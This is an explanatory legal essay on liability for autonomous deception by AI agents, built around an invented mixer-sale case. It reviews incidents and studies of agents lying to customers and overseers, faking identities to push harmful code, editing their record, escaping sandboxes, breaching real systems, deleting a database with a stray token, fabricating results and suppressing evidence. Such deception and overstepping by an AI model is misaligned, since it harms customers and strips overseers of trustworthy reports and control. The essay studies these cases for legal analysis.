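# Deception by Autonomous AI Systems: Which Harms Existing Law Does Not Cover

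## Deception by AI systems and the legal terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out the steps itself, such as reading files, writing to customers or placing orders. Agents sometimes deceive the people they deal with without being told to. The laws against lying, including fraud, perjury and the civil claim for deceit, developed to deal with human liars, and most of them depend on what the liar knew or wanted. Lawyers disagree about how well those laws work when the lie comes from software, and their disagreement is hard to follow without a few terms from computer science and law.

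An invented case illustrates most of these terms. A dealer in bakery equipment leases an AI sales agent from the company that built it. The dealer's sales manager gives the agent access to the stock and inspection records and assigns it one task, raising revenue this quarter. A bakery asks whether a dough mixer passed its inspection. The records show that it failed, but the agent replies that it passed. The same afternoon, the agent books a repair slot for that mixer in the dealer's workshop. The bakery buys the mixer for $40,000, and it breaks down within the month. The bakery loses that money and a good deal of business. Nobody at the dealer read the message before the agent sent it, and nobody at either company told the agent to lie.

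The company that built the agent is its developer. The dealer, which deployed the agent and gave it tools, is the operator. The sales manager who set the task is the user, and the bakery is an outsider.

### When a false statement counts as deception

In ordinary speech, to deceive people is to deliberately make them believe something one does not believe oneself. Purpose and belief both suggest a mind, and a court will not want to decide whether software has one. In 2023 the computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues avoided that question with a definition that refers only to behaviour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) restates their definition as follows: a system deceives a target about a proposition when the system intentionally causes the target's decision, the target believes the proposition although it is false, and the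 system does not itself believe it.

Belief here means acting as though something is true, when one would act differently if it were false. By this definition, the sales agent did not believe that "the mixer passed", because it booked a repair that it would not have booked for a machine in good condition.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a similar way. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. If the sale were certain even after an honest answer, an agent whose only task is revenue would do just as well by answering honestly. The sale was therefore the reason for the lie, and the agent intended it. The agent also intended the bakery's false belief, because the definition includes every step that the plan needs. It did not intend the bakery's lost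 business, because an honest answer would still bring in less revenue even if that loss were guaranteed. Lawyers would call intention in this sense direct intent. Some legal rules also recognise indirect intent, which covers side effects that were almost certain to follow.

A system can meet this definition of deception without using language or having thoughts. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small game. One player is strong nine times out of ten and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. The opponent sees only the move, and wants to attack only a weak player. The first player earns 2 points if the opponent does not attack and 1 point for making the move that suits its type, which for a weak player is to retreat. If a weak player retreats, the opponent can tell it is weak and attacks, so it scores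 1. If it defends, the opponent takes it for strong and does not attack, so it scores 2. Had the opponent been certain not to attack, the weak player would have retreated and scored 3, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. This counts as deception under the definition, even if each player is only a few lines of code.

Autonomous deception occurs when an AI system causes a false belief because doing so serves its task or goal, and no human asked for the deception. The system can do this with a literal falsehood, but *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) also includes omission and "pragmatic distortion", which means true statements that mislead by framing or emphasis. For example, the agent could have replied, accurately, that every mixer the dealer sells goes through inspection, and this would have sold the mixer just as well.

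Hallucination differs from deception because the false statement serves no goal of the system. *AI Deception* (2025) makes the same distinction, since a system that hallucinates gains nothing from what its audience then does. If the agent had been unable to open the inspection record and had written "passed" because sales messages usually read that way, the bakery would have received the same sentence and suffered the same loss. Shi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that overstates the evidence for a supplement. It may lack the facts, it may be agreeing with the customer because training rewarded agreement (sycophancy), or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the customer engaged. They call all three deception, though they treat sycophancy as a borderline case that for now mostly belongs with the unplanned errors. For legal purposes, the narrower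 definition is better, because a system that errs at random will sometimes tell a buyer that a sound mixer failed, while a system that misleads to make sales will do so when the truth would lose the sale.

One bad answer is not enough to tell which of these happened. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, though nothing in the program selects the denial for its misleading effect. Shkolnikov adds that even a system that does favour lies when they are useful may be following a pattern from its training data or from the role in its instructions, much as a person might read out a misleading script that someone else wrote. This is a good objection to calling the deception the system's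 own idea, but it matters less for liability, because the bakery has lost money wherever the strategy came from. If anything, it helps the bakery identify who may be liable, which would be the developer if the strategy came from training and the dealer if it came from the instructions. Establishing a system's aim in a real case is a separate and difficult problem of evidence.

Humans can also use AI to deceive. Criminologists distinguish crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI, a division that *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) takes from earlier work. If the sales manager in the mixer case had typed "tell them it passed", the case would be ordinary fraud, and the aim to deceive would belong to the human, as Shkolnikov notes of such uses. The instruction "Close the sale, whatever it takes" is harder to classify. It does not ask for a lie, so a lie that follows is still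 autonomous deception, but the instruction is also fairly damaging evidence against the manager.

### Whom the system deceives

In the mixer case, the agent deceives an outsider while serving its operator. A victim lost money and a business received it, which makes this the arrangement closest to the commercial fraud that courts already handle.

An agent can also deceive the people it works for. Suppose the dealer's manager is reviewing the week's sales and asks whether the bakery knew about the failed inspection. The agent says yes, because the truth would cancel the sale. The dealer is then a victim of its own agent, but it is still the most obvious defendant if the bakery sues. Any claim the dealer has would be against the developer, probably under the contract between them.

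The agent could also deceive its developer. Before release, the developer puts it through trial sales, and the agent answers every inspection question truthfully because that gets it through the trials. Nobody has lost money yet, but the developer now believes that its product does not lie to customers. When the bakery's lawyers later ask what the developer knew, it can truthfully say that it did not know the agent lied to customers.

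Shi and colleagues also sort deception by audience, into developers, evaluators and users. They define "users" as anyone who interacts with the finished system, which puts the bakery and the sales manager in one group. That grouping is adequate for measuring deception, but a court must distinguish the two because the manager set the system's task and the bakery is an outside party.

### The act and the mental element

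Most crimes have two parts, a wrongful act (*actus reus*) and a state of mind (*mens rea*). Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that because criminal punishment is severe, societies mostly reserve it for people who did wrong deliberately. Some civil claims also require a mental element.

The *Model Penal Code*, excerpted by UMKC School of Law, is a template for American criminal statutes and recognises four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them from most to least blameworthy and explains that the Code has only four in order to get rid of words like "maliciously" that had no fixed meaning. Strict liability ranks below all four and requires no mental state.

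| Basis of liability | Meaning | What it would take in the mixer case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent (purpose) | Wanting the result | The manager wants the bakery to believe the mixer passed |
| Knowledge | Awareness of the facts that make the act wrong | The manager reads the false message and lets it go out |
| Recklessness | Consciously taking an unjustified risk | The manager has seen the agent give false assurances before and leaves it running |
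| Negligence | Failing to take the care a reasonable person would take | The manager never thinks about the risk, though a careful manager would have tested for it |
| Strict liability | Liability for harm without proof of intent or carelessness | The manager's thoughts and precautions make no difference |

A person who deliberately avoids learning the facts still falls under the second row. Just Security notes that prosecutors can use this wilful blindness to establish a defendant's mental state.

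Lawyers and computer scientists define intent, the term at the top of the table, differently. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability*, people intend a result when it is their "conscious object" to cause it. Ward and colleagues designed their definition to avoid any claim about consciousness. An agent can therefore fully satisfy their test and still have no intent that a Pennsylvania court could recognise.

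Even if the court did recognise it, that would not help the prosecutor much, because the table is about the manager. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, gives an example similar to the mixer. A company lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors, and the system learns that false statements attract more investors. English law makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make false statements to investors. The court must decide whether the company knew or was reckless, and what the system "knew" is irrelevant. Knowledge is hard to show when no employee read the messages. Recklessness requires that the company was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably, which is also hard to show if the company had tested the system and thought such behaviour very unlikely.

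### What the bakery would have to prove

Deceit is the civil claim that a victim of a lie brings for lost money. The wording of its elements varies a little between American states. Justia's *CACI No. 1900. Intentional Misrepresentation*, a California jury instruction, lists five: a false statement (or a concealment); scienter, meaning knowledge that the statement is false or reckless disregard of whether it is true; intent that the victim rely on it; justified reliance; and loss.

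The bakery can show loss and reliance without much difficulty. It paid for a faulty mixer, and a buyer who asks a direct question of a seller with access to the records can reasonably trust a direct answer, although a clear warning that the agent makes mistakes would weaken the case for reliance. It is less clear whether the false statement counts as the dealer's. English courts have not yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on someone's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), but liability may arise where a business holds a chatbot out as speaking for it. A dealer does this almost as clearly as possible when it has an agent handle its sales correspondence under the dealer's own name.

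The claim fails on scienter. The inspector who failed the mixer knew it had failed but had never heard of the message. The manager knew that the agent was sending messages but not what this one said. Only the agent had both the inspection record and the message, and the bakery cannot plead the agent's knowledge because the agent is not a person.

The intent element also fails on a strict reading, though less clearly. The dealer wanted customers to believe its sales agent, but the Massachusetts jury instruction, *Intentional Misrepresentation or Fraud* (2024), requires that the defendant intended the plaintiff to rely on the false statement itself, and the dealer did not know this statement existed. English law leads to a similar result. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out how a group of senior lawyers think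 existing rules apply. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the lawyers accept that a chatbot's false statements could amount to deceit, but only if the developer or user intended the false output or was reckless about its truth, and also intended someone to believe it.

The bakery could still establish scienter by showing recklessness. In California, a person has scienter if they make statements without believing them and without knowing whether they are true or false, according to a 1963 decision quoted in Justia's *CACI No. 1903. Negligent Misrepresentation*. The bakery would have a good argument under this rule against a manager who had seen the agent invent two inspection results and left it running. If the manager had seen nothing, the bakery would have to fall back on a claim for carelessness.

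### Who can be a defendant

If a human salesman had told the lie, the bakery could sue him and a prosecutor could charge him with fraud. The bakery could also sue his employer through vicarious liability, which makes one person legally responsible for another's wrong. Nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system, because it has no legal personality, the status that allows people and companies to own property, make contracts and appear in court as parties. According to Enyo Law's account of the UK statement, nobody can be vicariously liable for what an AI system itself does either.

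The word "agent" causes confusion because in law it means someone with authority to act for another. The law often treats the agent's actions as the other's own. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that software does not become a legal agent just by looking and acting like one, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents under the common law.

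That leaves the developer, the operator and the user. The Law Commission lists more parties because separate firms may supply training data, adapt the model or write the software around it, but most of these firms did part of the developer's or operator's job. Each of the three has only partial control over the agent. The developer could have trained it differently but knew nothing about the bakery. The dealer, as operator, could have checked the messages but cannot inspect the model's internal workings. The manager, as user, chose the task but not how the agent would carry it out.

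If no person or company involved has the state of mind that the law requires, and no rule without such a requirement applies, there may be a liability gap. A liability gap is a harmful act for which the law can hold no person or company liable, although it could hold a human liable for doing the same. The comparison with a human is essential because, as the Law Commission points out, there are many harms for which nobody is liable even when only humans are involved. Those harms are no argument for new law about AI. The Commission raises the possibility of giving AI systems some form of legal personality, but it calls the idea potentially radical and doubts that current systems are advanced enough to warrant it.

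The proof required depends on who brings the case. A prosecutor must prove the act and the mental element beyond reasonable doubt, and in England can generally convict a company only by attributing a human being's conduct and state of mind to it. If the bakery sues, it must prove its loss and who caused it, but it need only show that its version is more likely true than not. How much it must prove about anyone's state of mind depends on the claim it brings.

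Regulators enforce rules that the legislature can base on the product and its effects. The European Union's AI Act, as Starace and colleagues summarize it, prohibits marketing or deploying AI systems that use deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. One bakery's $40,000 may well be too little to count as significant harm. If the agent told the same lie to every customer of every dealer that leases it, the rule would be easier to apply.

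## What AI systems have done without being told to deceive

Real cases are less clear-cut than the mixer sale. AI agents have deceived real people, but mostly during tests or in ways that did the victims little harm. Researchers have found much more deception in simulated businesses, where nobody gets hurt and they can control the instructions and check an agent's statements against the facts. These simulations cannot prove that a deployed agent would cheat a real customer, but they can give some idea of how often agents mislead and how little encouragement they need.

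### Fake identities in a British government test

The most serious deception of real people happened during a routine test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This government body examines advanced AI models, in part by setting them hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 evaluation of seven models over 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

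That agent was trying to get harmful code into an open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but a human maintainer has to approve each one. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent messages and files directly to people to persuade them or their AI coding tools to run the code.

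This fits the definition of autonomous deception well. Inventing support from several strangers only helps if the maintainer believes they are different people, so the false belief was part of the plan. The edits also suggest deception, since a system that was merely confused about the facts would have no reason to clean up its record after a challenge. AISI similarly judged that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive and that the deception arose from its pursuit of the task.

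The test conditions made this more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going outside the intended task, but in some runs the agent behaved the same way with all the instructions it needed. In *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, Liu and Gold report that Anthropic's response stressed the missing safeguards and the lack of any specific restriction on using the internet.

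The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. One member of the public opened some of the code, but suspected it was malicious and used an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI judged that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. It also could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional. What the agent understood makes no difference to the maintainer, but it would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prove the agent's intent.

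### The break-ins of July 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in the same month that their models had broken into real companies' systems during tests. Nolan (2026) describes both incidents in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*. OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack, which allegedly involved 700 agents, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026).

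Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure and found three intrusions. In each, Claude's task was to retrieve hidden information from another machine on a simulated network. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but it did, because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment. In the worst case, the model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data and continued after it had apparent evidence that the system was real. Another model stopped without being told to once it concluded that the system it had entered was not part of the exercise.

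Breaking into a computer is not in itself deception, and separate laws cover it. These models came closest to lying when one published harmful code in a public software library, where 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. People who install software from such a library presumably take it to be what it appears to be. But the model had wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, so it is hard to accuse it of deceiving real people. The clearest false statement in the episode was in Anthropic's prompt. Anthropic at first called the incidents more of an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test set-up and not in the models' aims, though it later reassessed them.

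### False statements in ordinary use

The real event closest to the mixer case involved a keyboard for sale on Facebook Marketplace. The seller, a Toronto technology reviewer named Matt Robb, was using Muse, a personal assistant that can act on its user's accounts. Meta had released it in the United States on 22 September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, says that Muse told a buyer named Usman that the keyboard was available, agreed a price and gave him Robb's home address. Usman, who thought throughout that he was writing to Robb, arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out and didn't know anyone was coming. Usman waited 20 minutes and gave up. An hour later Muse sent an apology, saying that the seller had "got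 tied up".

This could have been deception or hallucination. Sellers often write "I'm here" when a buyer turns up, so an agent imitating a seller could have produced the phrase for that reason alone. The message also did little to help the sale, since nobody was going to come downstairs. The apology is harder to dismiss as accidental, because the agent invented an excuse and kept up the pretence that Usman had been dealing with a person. Still, two text messages are weak evidence that the agent aimed to deceive him.

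What Robb had authorised is also in dispute. He had entered his address as the pickup location but told the Guardian that he never gave Muse permission to share it with buyers. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Muse was relying on a standing message setting, and Robb expected it to ask for another approval before a visit. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reported while Meta was still investigating that it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, treated the incident as a privacy problem. It was one for Robb, but the false statements went to Usman, who lost an evening's time but no money. Few people would sue over that, and a company could cause many such losses before a court heard about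 one. Other false statements have been more serious, such as a false homicide tip in Philadelphia.

Agents in ordinary use have also misled the people they work for. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collects public reports of many such incidents, some of which lasted for months. An agent running on the model Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its user had requested, then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Another assistant presented win rates and profits from a trading-strategy test it had never run. Google's Gemini used stored personal information about a user, and when the user asked how it knew, it said it had made a logical inference.

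Collections like this cannot show how common the behaviour is, because people seldom post about assistants that did their job. The quality of the evidence also varies. The assistant that invented test results later said it had made them up "to sound authoritative", but chatbots readily supply a motive when asked. The Gemini case is better evidence because the model's reasoning trace contained a plan to hide where the information came from, although researchers disagree about how reliable such traces are.

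### Simulated businesses

In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described the best-known early experiment in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, trade shares for a simulated firm that badly needed better results. GPT-4 received an inside tip about a profitable trade and acted on it, even though it knew that management disapproved of insider trading. When it reported to its manager, it hid the real reason for the trade, although nobody had told it to. Because the set-up was short and contained an obvious temptation, the experiment showed that a model could behave this way, but not how often one would in ordinary business.

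*Robber Bots* (2026) tested newer models over a simulated year. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School conducted the study with Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI in business settings. They presented it in May through New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. According to Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026), twenty commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each ran a vending-machine business, starting with $500 and a few snacks. They had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints. Some worked alone, while others competed in groups of four and could email their rivals. The models were told to maximise profit, and their instructions neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct.

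The agents told customers that defects were normal variation in the product, and they invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. Three of them formed a price cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It collapsed when one member caught another undercutting the agreed price. Price-fixing is a competition offence and need not involve a lie, but the refund cases are close to the mixer sale, because in both a customer asks a seller a question and gets a false answer that saves the seller money. The agents also paid for the text they generated, so long deliberation cost them money. Over time some stopped considering refund requests at all, and a customer whose complaint goes unanswered loses money even though no one has lied.

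Soltes and his colleagues give examples of misconduct but no rates. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) report rates from the same competitive simulation in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*. They studied 2,583 emails that agents from 13 models sent one another in 20 simulated years. An AI model sorted the emails, and a program then checked factual claims against the simulator's records. By this method, they found that 12.6% of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, price-fixing or a threat. At least one such email appeared in every simulated year and in 59 of the 79 businesses. False factual claims accounted for about 65% of these emails, or roughly one in twelve of all the emails studied.

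The 12.6% figure is reasonably solid as a measure of conduct. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with AI judges from two other companies, they got 11.5% and 10.4%. If anything, the figure is too low, because the AI judge caught only 57% of the bad emails in a set of 50 that one researcher had labelled by hand. Rates ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, but the models that made more money on their own were neither more nor less honest. Agents were more likely to send such an email when their stock was low or when the recipient had recently sent them one.

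It is much less clear whether the agents meant to deceive. Soltes told Harvard that the behaviour he observed "was not an accident" and that the agents acted deliberately to maximise profit. Li and colleagues, who read summaries of the agents' reasoning, are more cautious. Of 218 flagged emails with a summary available, the reasoning confirmed that the misconduct was intended in only 33, mostly about price-fixing. The main analysis found no confirmed intent behind any of the 131 false factual claims in the 218 emails. However, another 69 emails looked innocent until the researchers read the reasoning, which showed that the agent knew it was misrepresenting something.

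The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. An agent that proposes a price of $2.50 for snacks to a competitor is plainly trying to fix prices, which is clear without reading its private reasoning. The intent behind a false statement about a past payment is less clear. All 137 false payment claims in the study concerned facts that the agent could have looked up in its bank ledger, and in 73% of cases it had read the ledger within the previous simulated day. The claims could be lies or the result of very poor bookkeeping. Some of the 12.6% was probably autonomous deception, but nobody knows how much.

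There is little sign that more capable models deceive less. Claude Opus 5 set a profit record in a later run of the competitive simulation, finishing with an average of $11,182. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, in that run it invented supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

Vals AI, which evaluates AI models, asked six AI personal assistants to obtain a £350 train refund after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. Gemini lied to a bank, and another assistant told five companies about a family illness as leverage, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (2026). In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a simulation from McGill University, researchers told agents to maximise a company's profit and then showed them evidence of fraud and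 violent crime. Across 16 models, the agents suppressed the evidence in most instances. The gap in the records would have misled anyone investigating those crimes, without any false statement.

How far these agents acted on their own depends on how hard their instructions pushed them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives simulated refund agents different private notes. One tells the agent to resolve the request accurately and according to policy. Another tells it that the shop is under heavy pressure to cut cash refunds and that it must avoid paying one "by any means available to you in the conversation". The most explicit note supplies misleading lines to use, and the agent succeeds only if the customer never realises that a card refund was possible. The "any means" note resembles telling the mixer agent to close the sale whatever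 it takes, so a lie that follows is not very surprising. The vending agents are stronger evidence of agents acting on their own, because Li and colleagues searched most of the archived instructions and found no mention of deception or collusion.

### Who was deceived, what was lost and what the humans had asked for

Only the researchers who wrote the most explicit refund note had asked for a lie. The other people in these cases had usually set a goal without mentioning honesty in the instructions. A rule against misconduct might have helped, but it would not have been enough, because GPT-4 made its insider trade after being told that management disapproved. The real losses were small, and the cases most like ordinary commercial fraud all come from simulations.

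| Case | Who received a false picture | What they lost | What the humans had instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real people or companies** | | | |
| AISI's cyber tests | A software maintainer and other people online | Time and attention; AISI found no evidence of real-world harm | Solve a hacking challenge; no rule against contacting real people |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Nobody clearly; this was a break-in | Security of the company's systems | Complete a test in an isolated environment |
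| Anthropic's three intrusions | Possibly those who installed the harmful code | Credentials and private data | Find hidden information on a simulated network, with a false assurance that there was no internet access |
| Meta's Muse | The buyer, about whom he was writing to and whether the seller was home | A wasted trip; the seller lost some privacy | Handle Marketplace messages; the extent of the permission is in dispute |
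| Reports in *Scheming in the wild* | Mostly the agents' own users | Reliable work; any financial loss is unknown | Ordinary tasks, such as starting another model |
| **Experiments** | | | |
| Apollo's trading firm | The simulated manager | Nothing real | Trade shares profitably; management disapproved of insider trading |
| Vending-machine businesses | Simulated customers, suppliers and rival agents | Simulated refunds and payments | Make a profit; nothing about honesty |
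| Vals AI's train refund | A bank | Medical privacy, within the test | Obtain a refund after the deadline |
| McGill's company simulation | Anyone investigating the simulated crimes | Simulated evidence of fraud and violence | Maximise the company's profit |

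## The view that existing law already reaches the people responsible

People who think existing law is good enough accept that most of these agents lied without being told to, but they deny that this frees anyone from liability. They argue that a company that uses an agent has chosen the software, set its goal and connected it to customers, so courts can hold the company responsible for the result. They also say that courts have always inferred intent without direct evidence of what someone was thinking, and that many laws against misleading people do not require intent.

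### Officials who treat AI agents as tools

American regulators appointed by both parties have taken this position. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer protection agency. In April 2023 Lina Khan, its chair under President Biden, joined three other federal agencies in a statement on automated systems and announced that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". The joint statement dealt mostly with discrimination, but Khan made the same point about fraud. In July 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith, the FTC proposed a policy statement confirming that AI products get no exemption from its ban on deceptive business conduct. The proposal was aimed at companies that distort their systems' answers for what the FTC called "undisclosed ideological objectives", so in those cases a human intends to mislead.

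Andrew Ferguson, the Republican chair of the FTC, has applied the principle to agents. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, he objected to the idea that agents "break loose" or have their own desires. When companies claim this, he said, the audit trails show that someone told the agent to do something and it did it. "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences," he said, according to WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026). Ferguson also thinks it is too early for new laws, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The FTC has opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for safety. It plans to seek testimony from executives, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*.

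Ferguson's account of the facts does not fit every case. AISI found that nobody had told its agent to invent several people and put pressure on a software maintainer. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes an incident that gives the argument a stronger basis. In April, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a problem with its credentials. Despite explicit safety rules, it took an access token from an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database, all in about nine seconds. The agent disobeyed its instructions, but it used only the access that people had left available to it. By the same reasoning, the dealer in the mixer case is responsible for the false message, whatever it told the agent to write, because it put the agent in charge of answering customers. Brinsa adds that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports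 Ferguson's position.

The White House relies on the same principle but expects lawsuits to do much of the enforcement. On 15 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He also warned lawmakers against exempting AI companies from liability, according to *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026). *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he refused to let the government act as the companies' liability shield. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, wants product liability to discipline the industry instead of a system of government approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

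The economic argument for this view is that companies have a reason to prevent harm they expect to pay for, and they know their products far better than regulators do. Congress doesn't have to predict how agents will misbehave, because courts can deal with each harm as it comes.

Marcus (2026) agrees in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but sees no reason for this to rule out regulation. Product liability is also a poor fit for lies. It mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property, and American courts generally refuse to extend it to pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury or property damage. The $40,000 that the bakery paid for a bad mixer is such a loss, so the bakery would have to rely on contract, misrepresentation or consumer law.

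Lawsuits also depend on somebody finding out what happened. In October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes the force's warning that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. The threat of a lawsuit does little to encourage such disclosure, and may well discourage it.

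### How courts find intent without reading minds

These officials say little about claims that require intent, such as deceit. Gervais and Nay make a fuller legal argument in *The Phantom Agent*. They hold that courts infer intent from conduct, impute it from one person to another or construct it outright, depending on the rule's purpose, and that intent in law has never been a description of what someone was actually thinking.

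In the contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia landowner signed a paper selling his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because a reasonable buyer would have taken his words and conduct seriously. In criminal trials, juries infer intent from the circumstances. Companies have no thoughts, but American courts convict them by attributing an employee's state of mind to them, and sometimes by adding together what several employees knew. Tort law, which deals with civil wrongs, also accepts indirect intent, so people can intend a harm they would rather avoid.

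Gervais and Nay conclude that a court can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind the system if treating that conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the rule in question. They compare this with the way an employer is responsible for an employee's conduct. On their view, the court does not need to decide whether the system really has intentions.

On this account, a vague instruction such as "negotiate the best available terms" makes the employer's position worse, because someone who gives an agent wide discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it. Gervais and Nay also think that companies can no longer claim to be surprised when agents lie. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, their AI agents made up budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in the agents' instructions.

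The experiment is fairly weak evidence of fraud. People often bluff about their budgets, and courts tolerate much of it. Gervais and Nay do not give a rate for the misrepresentations, and an AI coding agent built, ran and initially evaluated the experiment with little human steering. But together, the experiment and the vending-machine studies make it harder for a dealer to say that nobody could have expected this from a sales agent.

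To decide when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, Gervais and Nay propose five factors:

| Factor | Why it matters | The mixer case |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The further a system goes beyond its instructions, the less its conduct looks like mechanical execution | Strong: the manager asked for revenue, and the agent came up with the lie |
| Goal persistence | Working around obstacles towards the same objective suggests purpose | Uncertain: the agent got past a failed inspection, but one message is little to go on |
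| Inducement of reliance | Designing a system to inspire trust makes the resulting reliance foreseeable | Strong: the agent answered a direct question in the dealer's name |
| Opacity | If nobody can reconstruct why a system acted, demanding proof of a human's intent may defeat good claims | Moderate: the model's workings are obscure, but the inspection record and repair booking are not |
| Deployment context | Courts should be readier to find intent in high-risk fields or where users are vulnerable | Weak: this was an ordinary sale between two businesses |

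On balance, the factors favour the bakery. Evidence that the agent had told other buyers the same lie would make the second factor much stronger. However, Gervais and Nay do not say how much each factor weighs or how many are enough. They accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in tort law but not in criminal law, which is sensible but leaves a dealer's lawyer much room to dispute intent.

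The bakery would struggle to prove deceit because nobody at the dealer knew that the message was false. Gervais and Nay address this problem with agency law. In American law, a principal (the person an agent acts for) is generally liable when a human agent with apparent authority lies, even if the principal knew nothing about it. If courts extended this rule to software, the bakery could hold the dealer liable for the agent's lie without showing that a manager was dishonest.

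That extension is the most doubtful step in the argument. The rule makes a principal liable for a wrong the agent committed, and software that cannot be a legal agent cannot commit one. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the summary of American agency law that Gervais and Nay rely on, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, which is close to Ferguson's hammer. Ferguson and *The Phantom Agent* would both hold the dealer liable, but a hammer has no knowledge to attribute to anyone. If the agent is only a tool, the dealer made a false statement without knowing it was false, and the deceit claim still fails.

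Gervais and Nay are more cautious about criminal law, which they describe as a "backstop". They would not attribute a guilty mind to an AI system. A prosecutor could still charge a person who recklessly deployed a system or deliberately avoided finding out how it behaved, but they think civil liability and regulators will often be more suitable.

### Laws against misleading people that require no intent

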